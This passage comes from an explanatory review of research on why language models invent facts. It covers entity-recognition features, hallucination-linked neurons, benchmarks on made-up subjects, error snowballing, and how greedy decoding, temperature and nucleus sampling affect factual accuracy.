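A hypothetical feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Several real features also responded almost only to one of the two groups. The best were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of subject. One was active on unfamiliar names, including the made-up player Wilson Brown and the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and on changed titles, such as "20 Angry Men" for the film *12 Angry Men*.

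In the Gemma models, recall works roughly as follows:

1. Early layers combine the parts of a name at its last token.
2. In the middle layers, features there mark the name as known or unknown.
3. Later attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, move facts about the subject to the place where the model predicts the next token. They give more weight to a known name than to an unknown one.

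To test whether the features affected the third step, the researchers added a feature's direction d to the model's activations x:

x_new = x + α × d

The number α sets the strength of the change. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name even for familiar subjects, while adding the known-name feature increased it. If the later layers give little weight to the name, the surrounding words have more influence on the prediction, which may help explain why a continuation about an unfamiliar footballer relies so heavily on what is typical of footballers.

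The same features affected whether the assistant versions of the models refused to answer. When the researchers added the unknown-name feature, the smallest Gemma 2 model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model so that it could no longer produce this feature. Adding the known-name feature had a smaller effect overall, but it could make the model invent an answer to a question it had previously refused, such as one about Wilson Brown.

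The direction added in these interventions was about twice as large as the model's normal activation at that point, so the result is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it usually does. Removing the feature is better evidence of its usual role because it adds nothing artificial. The effects were also weaker in the two larger models.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in base models, which have no training in refusing questions. Post-training seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to refusal. A base model given "Ivo Tarnbeck (born" may therefore detect an unfamiliar name and still write a date.

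Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduces a study of similar mechanisms in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found signs that the model refuses to answer by default. Features linked to the assistant's role activated features that represent being unable to answer, and features for names in general activated one for unknown names. A familiar name or a question with a known answer activated other features that suppressed this default.

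A model's refusal mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. According to VentureBeat, the model may then give a confident but wrong answer about a well-known person, although it would have refused a question about an obscure one. For example, if somebody asks how many goals a famous striker scored for his first youth club, his name may be enough to switch off the refusal, even if the model has not learned the number. If this happens often, an assistant could be most likely to invent details about moderately famous people, whose names it recognizes but whose lives it has learned only in outline.

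A model's report that it knows a person is unreliable. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a subject, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the known-name feature shifted the answers towards "yes", and adding the unknown-name feature shifted them towards "no", though the effect on unknown names was slight.

A model can also be more or less familiar with a subject. Zhong and colleagues examined two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, just before they began to list a paper's authors. A simple linear formula applied to the activations at that point accounted for 61.5% and 58.5% of the variation in citations, on a logarithmic scale, while the title's wording accounted for only 13%. The models made fewer errors on papers that were more familiar by this measure. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity signal, the model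 made more errors on papers it would otherwise have got right, and random changes of the same size had less effect. So before these models write the first name, their activations contain some information about how likely they are to fail.

### Neurons that predict false answers

Other researchers have looked for a warning sign in individual neurons, the small computing units inside the feed-forward layers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each trivia question in a set. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. They then calculated how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, and fitted a classifier that could use only a small number of neurons. They called the neurons whose activity pointed towards a false answer H-Neurons.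 These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in the six models tested.

Four of the models show the range of results. The figures in brackets come from classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about made-up things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |
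| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |

This accuracy is impressive for so few neurons, but it would be too low for checking an article. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would misjudge about 6 details in a biography with 30, assuming it worked as well on prose as on trivia. On questions about made-up things, the Llama-3.1-8B classifier did worse than random neurons, so the signal does not carry over reliably to such questions in every model.

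When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons that signal factual errors, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers under pressure and obey harmful requests. Suppressing the neurons tended to have the opposite effect. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. The effects were not always steady, and amplification sometimes reduced compliance.

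Classifiers fitted to the assistants also detected false answers in the corresponding base models, and post-training had made relatively little change to the neurons they use. The tendency therefore seems to begin in pretraining. "Compliance" is an awkward word for it in a base model, which has no user to please. Gao and colleagues attribute the tendency to next-token prediction, which shapes both kinds of model.

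Gao and colleagues found that simply suppressing the neurons was not enough to control false answers, and they warn that a better method would have to keep the model useful. They identified the neurons from short trivia answers, so it is uncertain how well the neurons predict a false date halfway through an article.

### Knowing a fact but failing to use it

A model that writes the wrong name may still have learned something about the right one. Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o multiple-choice questions about the same 9,108 papers. Each question offered the true list of authors and three false lists of the same length from the same field. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o had recalled almost no authors unaided, but it chose the right list 79% of the time, after a correction for lucky guesses.

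GPT-4o might have guessed the right list from the paper's topic and year, which can make some names more plausible than others. The researchers therefore tried false lists that included a real collaborator of the first author, who would often fit the topic and period equally well. GPT-4o did worse on these but still scored far above chance, which supports their conclusion that many of the errors are failures of retrieval. But recognizing a list takes less knowledge than writing one, so GPT-4o may have stored only a weak association between the title and some of the names.

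A model may retrieve only some of the facts about a subject. When GPT-4o named at least one correct author, it missed the first author in 41.7% of cases and the tenth in 70.5%. Similarly, a model continuing a footballer's article may give the correct club but the wrong number of appearances.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different kind of retrieval. Their Scientist QA test has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both, then adds a fact that rules one out. One of their illustrations describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity.

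The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately, with one question for each scientist, to see whether a model made a mistake despite answering both simpler questions correctly. None of the models could search the web.

| Model and setting | All questions: errors | Both facts known: errors | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
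| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

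In most settings, more than half of the errors occurred even though the model had given each of the two facts correctly on its own. Still, every model made errors more often when it had missed at least one of the facts. Gemini's high percentages in the last column come from fewer than 100 errors in each setting. Gemini also helped write the questions, so its low error rates can't be fairly compared with those of the other models.

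When Hu and colleagues supplied profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.38%. The models could therefore compare the two people when given the information, but had trouble recalling and using the right fact from memory.

Fame does not explain the wrong choices. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, yet all the models made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. Hu and colleagues suspect more specific associations, such as those between a person and an award or institution, but can't confirm this without access to the models' training text.

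These errors are also hard to detect from a model's internal activations. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, methods that read those activations scored between 0.569 and 0.657, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A signal that a name is familiar would not help much, since both scientists may be familiar.

Choosing between two names in Scientist QA should be easier than writing one in free continuation, because the right answer is on the page and a blind guess succeeds half the time. Other features make the test harder. It deliberately includes a rival name, and the answer may depend on something a person did not do, which the opening of an encyclopedia article rarely mentions. An error rate of 37% on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how many details in an article would be false. Hu and colleagues place open-ended fabrication from missing knowledge outside the scope of their test.

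The test is more informative about mix-ups between similar people. Lee and colleagues' model credited Gayle Forman with a Nicholas Sparks novel. Nobody had offered Forman as an option, but the model may have produced her name through its associations. It might have correctly named Sparks if asked directly. To find out how common this is, researchers could collect false details from free continuations and ask the same model about each one separately.

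With more reasoning, Claude's error rate fell from 23.90% to 6.22% and DeepSeek's from 37.23% to 10.56%, but GPT-5.2 improved only slightly and Gemini not at all. A base model that must continue straight after "(born" cannot work through the alternatives in writing before giving the date.

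## What a model writes when it lacks the fact

A base model given "Ivo Tarnbeck (born" has no date to recall, but it still has to write the next token. It has five main options.

| Option | How the Tarnbeck article might continue |
|---|---|
| Invent | "14 March 1991) is a Danish professional footballer" |
| Repeat earlier text | The same sentence again and again, word for word |
| Drift into formulaic text | "He played for Hobro IK in 2010. He played for Hobro IK in 2011. He played …" |
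| Change the subject | A "References" heading, or the opening of an article about someone else |
| Stop | A marker that ends the text |

Formulaic text can also contain invented details. In the example, each new season is another false claim. Exact repetition adds no new false claims and, unlike invention, is easy to notice.

### From repetition to invention

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) used four sets of prompts to study which of these options models fall back on when they don't know the answer.

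| Set | Size | What the model had to write |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaFacts | 95 questions | Lists of widely known facts, such as the colours of the Olympic rings |
| BioGeneration | 125 people | Biographies of people at five levels of popularity |
| Qampari | 100 questions | Lists based on Wikipedia, such as manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami |
| FakeQampari | Qampari's questions with the names changed | Lists about made-up subjects, such as manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura" |

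The list prompts usually asked for 25 answers, which was often more than existed. The Olympic rings have only five colours, for example, which left 20 places with no correct answer. The researchers counted each answer as correct or invented the first time it appeared and as a repetition after that. They mostly used greedy decoding, so random choice can't explain the main results.

The Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, allow the clearest comparison because their developers trained all eight sizes on the same text in the same way. Ivgi and colleagues also tested OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, as well as copies of some models saved earlier in training. Some models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further on requests and suitable responses.

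The smallest models mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones repeated less and gave more correct answers, but they also invented more. This was still true when the prompt didn't ask for a particular number of answers. Between the smaller and larger Pythia models, repetitions fell from an average of 16.4 to 9.7 per list, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. In biographies of very obscure people, the larger models made more claims and more of them were invented.

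Longer training had a similar effect. Early in training, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated answers, and later it gave both correct and invented answers more often. After instruction tuning, models also tended to invent answers instead of repeating them. The tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception because it often stopped early or changed the subject, but when it did answer, it invented the answer no less often.

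The questions about fictitious subjects had no correct answers. Invented answers accounted for about 15% of the output of Pythia models with fewer than one billion parameters, and over 30% for larger ones. In a full list of 25, that would be about four different inventions for the smaller models and about eight for the larger ones. None of the Pythia models abstained.

These results are compatible with larger models being more accurate overall. Roughly speaking,

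share of details invented = share the model can't supply × chance that it invents one when it can't

Suppose a small model lacks 80% of the facts an article needs and invents a detail in 15% of those cases. It will then invent 12% of the details. A larger model that lacks only 30% of the facts, but invents a detail in 30% of those cases, will invent 9%. The larger model invents less on average because it lacks fewer facts. But both models lack every fact about Tarnbeck, so the larger one will invent details twice as often there. When the smaller model doesn't invent a detail, it often repeats itself instead, so its lower rate isn't a sign of caution.

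Developers usually train base models on stretches of text cut to a fixed length, with few natural endings, so the models seldom stop. Ivgi and colleagues tried to teach them to change the subject instead by starting the prompt with three short, complete lists, each followed by a new topic. The Llama models then changed the subject much more often, but Pythia and OLMo still invented more than seven answers per list on average. When the researchers told instruction-tuned models to give only facts they were sure of, nearly all of those models invented more than they did without the instruction.

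### Describing things that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models with made-up subjects on a much larger scale. Their program generated 62,411 names of things that do not exist. About 59% were technical terms, and most of the rest were names of events.

The program made each term by replacing half the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For events and other named things, it joined a common pattern to a more distinctive word, as in "Battle for Wagner". It then discarded every name that occurred in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and other text. A few of the remaining names may refer to something real. The researchers left out names of people for privacy, so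 the test has no direct equivalent of Tarnbeck.

They asked 21 models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, whether each thing existed, what it was, when it happened or first appeared, and where. Another model judged whether each response abstained. Expressing doubt or asking for more context counted as abstaining, and any other response counted as a hallucination. The table gives the rates for some of the models on a sample of 1,200 events and other named things.

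| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.1% | 47.8% | 20.1% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |

GPT-OSS rarely accepted that a made-up thing existed when asked directly, but when asked where the thing was, it usually answered as if it existed. "Where did it take place?" implies that something took place, much as "(born" implies that a birth date or birth name is known. A model may therefore be able to reject a made-up subject but fail to do so when the wording implies that the subject exists.

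Larger models were not consistently better or worse. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model hallucinated more than the 8-billion one on most questions, which resembles the pattern Ivgi and colleagues found. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate for dates of named things fell from 32.1% in the smallest model to 10.0% in the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 33.4% in the largest. Models trained for medicine or law did not reliably do better on made-up terms from their own fields. A medical version of Gemma had a much lower rate than the general model, but medical and legal versions of Mistral had higher rates.

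A low rate can also reflect a general reluctance to answer. Llama 3.1 8B abstained relatively often even on common, real things. Some abstentions still contained errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 included something false or nonexistent.

To test whether made-up names are a good stand-in for rare ones, the researchers compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. Abstention rates for made-up names had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare real names, but only 0.322 with those for common names. A linear relationship therefore accounts for about 57% of the variation for rare names and 10% for common ones. Models tend to treat a festival that hardly appears in their training text much as they treat one that never existed. But the correlation covers only how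 often they abstain, not whether their answers are correct, and a model can be right about a rare festival but is always wrong when it describes a made-up one as real.

The researchers noticed that commercial assistants with web search often did better, probably because the search found no matches. Web search would help with Tarnbeck, but less with a real player whom a few web pages mention without giving a birth date.

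### How one passage changes as it grows

Ivgi and colleagues found that within a single text, models usually gave correct answers first, then invented some, then repeated themselves, which reverses the shift from repetition to invention seen in stronger models. One model, asked for 25 planets in our solar system, listed the eight planets and then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. It filled the last 12 places by repeating the last four names. The researchers counted the five extra names as hallucinations, but astronomers once classed all five as planets, so the model was still drawing on related knowledge when it ran out of correct answers.

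The researchers measured this order by the share of neighbouring pairs in which the second answer was at the same stage as the first or at the next one. All 24 pairs in the planet list meet this test, so the list scores 1. The same 25 answers in random order would score about 0.67 on average. Every combination of model and list they tested followed the expected order far more closely than chance would explain.

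Biographies change more gradually. Llama 3 8B's biography of the actress Elsa Pataky began with mostly true claims about her films, marriage and birth. It then described her parents, two older brothers and first film role, and the automatic checker marked nearly all of this as false. After that, the text returned to her films and marriage in slightly different words before repeating whole sentences. The checker wasn't fully reliable, since it marked the claim that *The Orphanage* is a film as both true and false.

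The researchers also divided the number of different tokens in a text by its total length. This ratio was typically between 0.7 and 0.8 for Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens, but it fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens in weaker models' biographies of obscure people. A long continuation about an obscure footballer may therefore become visibly repetitive, but only after giving several plausible false details.

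### How one error can lead to another

The Pataky biography gave her father the invented name José Luis Pataky and then described him as partly Hungarian, which suits a Hungarian surname.

Fitting later details to earlier ones can cause errors even where the model has learned the right answer. Suppose a footballer was born in 1981 and made his senior debut in 1999, and the model has learned the debut year but not the birth year. If it writes that he was born in 1991, a 1999 debut would make him about eight years old at the time. The false birth year therefore makes the model less likely to write 1999 and more likely to write a false debut year, such as 2009.

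Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models make mistakes of this kind. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Each question required several steps of reasoning, but both models gave "yes" or "no" as their very first token more than 95% of the time. When the answer was wrong, the model went on to justify it. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. (That product is actually 9,685.)

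The researchers then asked the same model about the false claim in a new session, for instance whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. If the model rejected the claim, they concluded that its first answer had led it to say something it could otherwise recognize as false. GPT-4's results follow.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answers | False justifications rejected in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
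| Is this number prime? | Yes | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Did any senator from this state attend this college? | No | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Do these flights connect two cities? | No | 88.4% | 94.3% |

On average, GPT-4 answered 83% of the questions wrongly and rejected 87% of its false justifications. ChatGPT answered 60% wrongly and rejected 67%. The rejection rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers asked only about false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well. Still, a "no" to a direct question about divisibility at least conflicts with the model's earlier claim.

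When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, wrong answers fell to 3.9% for GPT-4 and 9.4% for ChatGPT. This suggests that answering too early had caused most of the mistakes. But errors could still build on each other within the reasoning. In about 95% of its remaining wrong answers, GPT-4 had used false steps that it rejected when asked about them separately.

These experiments tested only question answering, though the researchers expected the same problem in open-ended writing. Their questions also make the problem unusually likely, because no true explanation can support a wrong answer. If a model classifies a prime number as not prime, any factors it gives must be wrong. A wrong birth year for a player restricts later details much less, since the position, clubs and number of goals could all still be right.

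### Tests on long passages

Min and colleagues suggested two reasons why precision is lower late in a biography: the facts there are rarer, and earlier errors lead to more errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people using greedy decoding. Factual precision was 94.5% when they asked for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for 500. Assuming the first 100 words of the longer biographies were as accurate as the short ones, and that claims were evenly spread, the remaining 400 words would be about 89.5% accurate.

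To test whether errors spread, the researchers made a true first sentence false and had GPT-4o continue the text. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

| Part of the biography | Precision with the original opening | Precision with the false opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

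The false opening made almost no difference to the rest. Zhao and colleagues also found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, and no clear correlation between errors in claims further apart. However, a birth date that is wrong by one year hardly conflicts with other facts about a career. A false nationality or profession might have led to more errors.

Length alone did not seem to make the model's writing less accurate. In one test, GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life and then wrote 200 words about their career. Extending the first part from 100 to about 400 words barely changed the accuracy of the second, from 92.5% to 92.3%.

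Running out of reliable facts mattered more. GPT-4o got 86.0% of its claims right when it wrote separate 400-word texts on a person's early life and career, and 88.3% right when it divided each 400-word text equally between the two topics. The difference was similar for other pairs of topics. This supports Min and colleagues' first explanation, though the gap is only two or three percentage points and comes from a single model.

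In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found a stronger link between neighbouring errors in open models. A version of Claude with web search judged each claim in long passages written by Qwen3 models. The table covers only passages with both supported and unsupported claims, so that subjects a model got entirely wrong do not distort the comparison.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
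|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

If each claim depended only on the one before it, the correlation would equal the difference between the two percentages. That gives 0.21 for the largest model in the table, about twice the figure for GPT-4o. But a correlation does not prove that one error caused the next, because a biography may have reached a part of the person's life that the model has learned little about, such as childhood.

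In another experiment, Chakrabarti adjusted the models' token probabilities after the first error by comparing them with those of a larger model. This cut later unsupported claims by 35–74%. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the two models the same, to avoid simply making the smaller model resemble the larger one. Which tokens it favoured still depended on the larger model, so this is a less direct test of whether errors spread than planting an error and checking what the model writes next.

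The paper's title also makes the larger models sound worse than they were. On biography prompts, the estimated error rate of the smallest Qwen3 model rose from 97% at the start of a response to about 99% at the end. The rate for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 14% to about 45%. That was a far greater relative increase, but the largest model's error rate was still much lower at the end, and the smallest model's rate could hardly have risen further.

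Other kinds of long output also become less reliable towards the end. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) describes this pattern in summaries of long documents. The document supplies the facts, so the model's failure to remember them is a less likely explanation. Fan and colleagues found more hallucinations later in conversations and attributed the increase to errors carried over from earlier turns.

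### The chance that a whole biography is true

A high accuracy rate for single claims can still leave few biographies free of errors. Suppose that a biography makes 20 claims, each true with probability 0.9, and that the claims are independent of each other. The probability that all 20 are true is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

So only about 12% of such biographies would be entirely true, even though the average one would have just two false claims.

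Claims in a biography are not independent, mainly because a model knows some people much better than others. Suppose that half of the biographies are about well-known people, for whom each claim is true with probability 0.98, and the other half are about obscure people, for whom the probability is 0.82. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that a randomly chosen biography is entirely true is now

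(0.98²⁰ + 0.82²⁰) ÷ 2 ≈ (0.668 + 0.019) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.34

The share of error-free biographies rises from 12% to 34% because the errors are concentrated in fewer biographies. Those with errors average about three each, compared with 2.3 if the claims were independent. Nearly all the error-free biographies are about well-known people. An obscure person's biography has only about a 2% chance of being entirely true.

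Correlation between neighbouring claims has a smaller effect. If 90% of claims are true overall and the correlation between neighbours is 0.1, as in GPT-4o's biographies, a true claim follows another true claim 91% of the time. The chance that all 20 claims are true is then 0.9 × 0.91¹⁹, or about 15%. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to about 18%.

These examples keep average accuracy at 90%, but it may fall if one error makes another more likely. Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.9 at the start and after any true claim, but only 0.8 after a false one. A biography of 20 claims still has a 12% chance of being entirely true, because the lower probability applies only after an error. Biographies with an error have more false claims on average, and in a long text, average accuracy falls to about 89%.

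## How random word choice adds errors

A model can write a false birth year even when it gives the true one the highest probability, because programs often pick tokens partly at random. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, avoids that kind of error but still produces a false year when the most probable one is false. The harm from this randomness therefore depends on how often the model's most probable answer is true.

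### Five candidates for one birth year

Suppose a model is about to write the birth year in an article about a real footballer. It gives five years probabilities of 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. Each year is a single token, and the most likely year is correct. Greedy decoding always writes the correct year, while plain random sampling writes it 35% of the time.

Developers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, written T, which changes the probabilities before the draw:

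new probability = (old probability)^(1/T) ÷ sum of (old probability)^(1/T) over all tokens

A temperature of 1 changes nothing. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the method turns into greedy decoding as T approaches 0, and very high temperatures make all tokens equally likely. At T = 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results, so the true year's chance rises to

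0.35² ÷ (0.35² + 0.20² + 3 × 0.15²) = 0.1225 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 0.53

At T = 2 it falls to 0.27.

Nucleus sampling instead drops the least likely tokens and draws from the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9 it keeps all five years, because the first four add up to 0.85, so it still picks the right year only 35% of the time. With p = 0.5 it keeps two years and picks the right one 64% of the time (0.35 ÷ 0.55). Nucleus sampling helps more when the model is nearly certain. If the true year had a probability of 0.95, p = 0.9 would remove every alternative, whereas plain sampling would pick a wrong year one time in twenty.

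Now suppose the year with probability 0.35 is false and the one with probability 0.20 is true. Greedy decoding is then always wrong, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 is right 20% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 17%.

*Control the Temperature* (2025) defines a measure called sampling risk that covers both situations. It is the accuracy of a greedy continuation minus the average accuracy when the program samples one token and then continues greedily, so a negative value means that sampling helps. For the birth year, the risk is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 if the most likely year is correct and 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 if the second most likely year is correct.

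Over many articles, a calibrated model's top year would be true in 35% of such slots, its second year in 20%, and each of the others in 15%. Greedy decoding would then be right 35% of the time, and sampling from all five years would be right

0.35² + 0.20² + 3 × 0.15² = 23% of the time

In 100 such slots, greedy decoding would write 65 false years and sampling would write 77. Randomness adds a net 12 errors, but most of the errors would occur without it. The two methods do equally badly on a birthday the model has never seen, and neither can give Ivo Tarnbeck a true birth date.

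### Continuing real Wikipedia openings

In *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on encyclopedia text. They gave a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on news the title and first sentence of each of the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia articles of 2017. The model continued each article, and an automatic checker compared the first five sentences it wrote with Wikipedia.

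The researchers also tested beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at once and extends those with the highest total probability. They set p to 0.4 for nucleus sampling, so it was only mildly random.

| Method | Sentences supported | Supported, without repeats | Supported share of the sentences the checker could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 13.9% | 11.4% | 70.8% |
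| Greedy decoding | 19.6% | 12.1% | 78.7% |
| Beam search | 25.5% | 11.9% | 84.5% |

Greedy decoding and beam search led in the first column mostly because they repeated statements. One published continuation of Princess Margaret's article repeats its first sentence over and over. When the researchers counted each supported statement only once, the three methods scored almost the same. Nucleus sampling still produced more sentences that Wikipedia contradicted, so the randomness added false statements without much reducing the number of different true ones.

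Human checkers found less difference between greedy decoding and mild sampling. For 200 of the prefixes, they judged 42.2% of the sentences they could settle to be supported under greedy decoding, compared with 41.4% under top-k sampling and 64.6% under beam search. Top-k sampling draws from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, in this case only two. The automatic checker caught fewer than 6% of the sentences that people judged false, which helps explain why its scores were so much higher.

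Beam search has since fallen out of use in chatbots, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Like greedy decoding, it searches for probable text, and *FLEET* (2026) points out that such a search will systematically favour a false continuation if the model assigns it a high probability.

### FactualityPrompts

In 2022, Lee and colleagues introduced a larger test called FactualityPrompts. Its prompts, about 16,000 sentences, half true and half false, come from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that links claims to Wikipedia articles. The earlier example sentences about lung cancer and alcohol are two of these prompts.

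The test first sets aside continuations that state no facts, such as opinions and small talk. It then applies the two measures from the TopicPrefix experiment to the rest:

named-entity error = names absent from the Wikipedia article ÷ all names in the continuations

entailment ratio = continuations that a Wikipedia sentence supports ÷ all continuations checked

"Names" here means everything that a standard name-detection program picks out. Partial matches count, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". For the entailment ratio, a program finds the sentences in the article most similar to the continuation, and a language model checks whether they support it. A continuation that is merely compatible with them doesn't count.

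Named-entity error misses some mistakes. Swapping a footballer's first and last clubs doesn't raise it, for example, because both clubs are in his article.

To see whether the measures agreed with human judgement, one of the researchers checked 200 continuations against Wikipedia. This researcher's verdicts had a correlation of 0.81 with the entailment ratio and −0.77 with named-entity error. The second figure is negative because more errors mean less accurate text. When the verdicts came from a majority vote of the same researcher and two paid online workers, the correlations fell to 0.47 and −0.46. Lee and colleagues emphasize the stronger figures, which depend on one person who helped design the test. The measures are more convincing for comparing methods over thousands of continuations than for judging any single continuation.

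The researchers tested greedy decoding and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 on five models trained on the same text. The next table gives the named-entity errors.

| Parameters | True prompts, nucleus | True prompts, greedy | False prompts, nucleus | False prompts, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.69% | 48.55% | 67.71% | 54.24% |
| 357 million | 56.70% | 43.04% | 60.80% | 46.79% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.42% | 39.87% | 56.82% | 45.02% |
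| 8.3 billion | 40.59% | 28.06% | 47.49% | 32.29% |
| 530 billion | 33.30% | 20.85% | 40.49% | 27.95% |

Larger models made fewer errors, but the decoding method mattered almost as much. On true prompts, the 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding did better than the 530-billion-parameter model with nucleus sampling.

Random sampling added 12 to 15 percentage points to the error rate at every model size. Because other errors became rarer in larger models, sampling's share of the total grew from 24% in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. These are net figures, since sampling also replaces some false first choices with true ones. Nearly two-thirds of the largest model's error rate remained under greedy decoding, which still produced mix-ups such as crediting Gayle Forman with a Nicholas Sparks novel.

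Greedy decoding also made the text much more repetitive, as the results for true prompts show.

| Parameters | Supported, nucleus | Supported, greedy | Repetition, nucleus | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 0.94% | 8.36% | 0.58% | 59.06% |
| 357 million | 2.01% | 14.25% | 0.55% | 45.18% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.93% | 12.91% | 0.24% | 33.13% |
| 8.3 billion | 7.07% | 22.80% | 0.11% | 19.41% |
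| 530 billion | 11.80% | 31.94% | 0.13% | 15.88% |

Ivgi and colleagues later also found that random sampling reduced repetition but increased invention. Massarelli and colleagues had found that repeated true sentences inflate this kind of score, so repetition may explain part of greedy decoding's lead in supported continuations.

False prompts led to more errors than true ones at every model size. Under nucleus sampling, the gap grew from 4.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 7.2 in the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at imitating the prompt, whether it is true or false. Under greedy decoding, the gap rose and fell between 3.8 and 7.1 points as model size increased, which weakens the evidence that it grows steadily with size.

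### Less randomness later in the sentence

Lee and colleagues thought that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at its beginning. For example, a sentence that starts with "Samuel Witwer's father is" could still be true until the model adds "a Lutheran minister". Massarelli and colleagues had already tried a similar idea, sampling the first token of each sentence and finishing it with beam search. In their human evaluation, this method produced the largest share of different supported statements, 23.3% of sentences compared with 20.1% for ordinary beam search.

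Factual-nucleus sampling, the method Lee and colleagues proposed, lowers p gradually instead:

p_t = max{ω, p × λ^(t−1)}

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the threshold falls, and ω is its minimum. The threshold resets after each full stop. The table uses p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, with the same probabilities as before for the true birth year (0.35) and the four false years.

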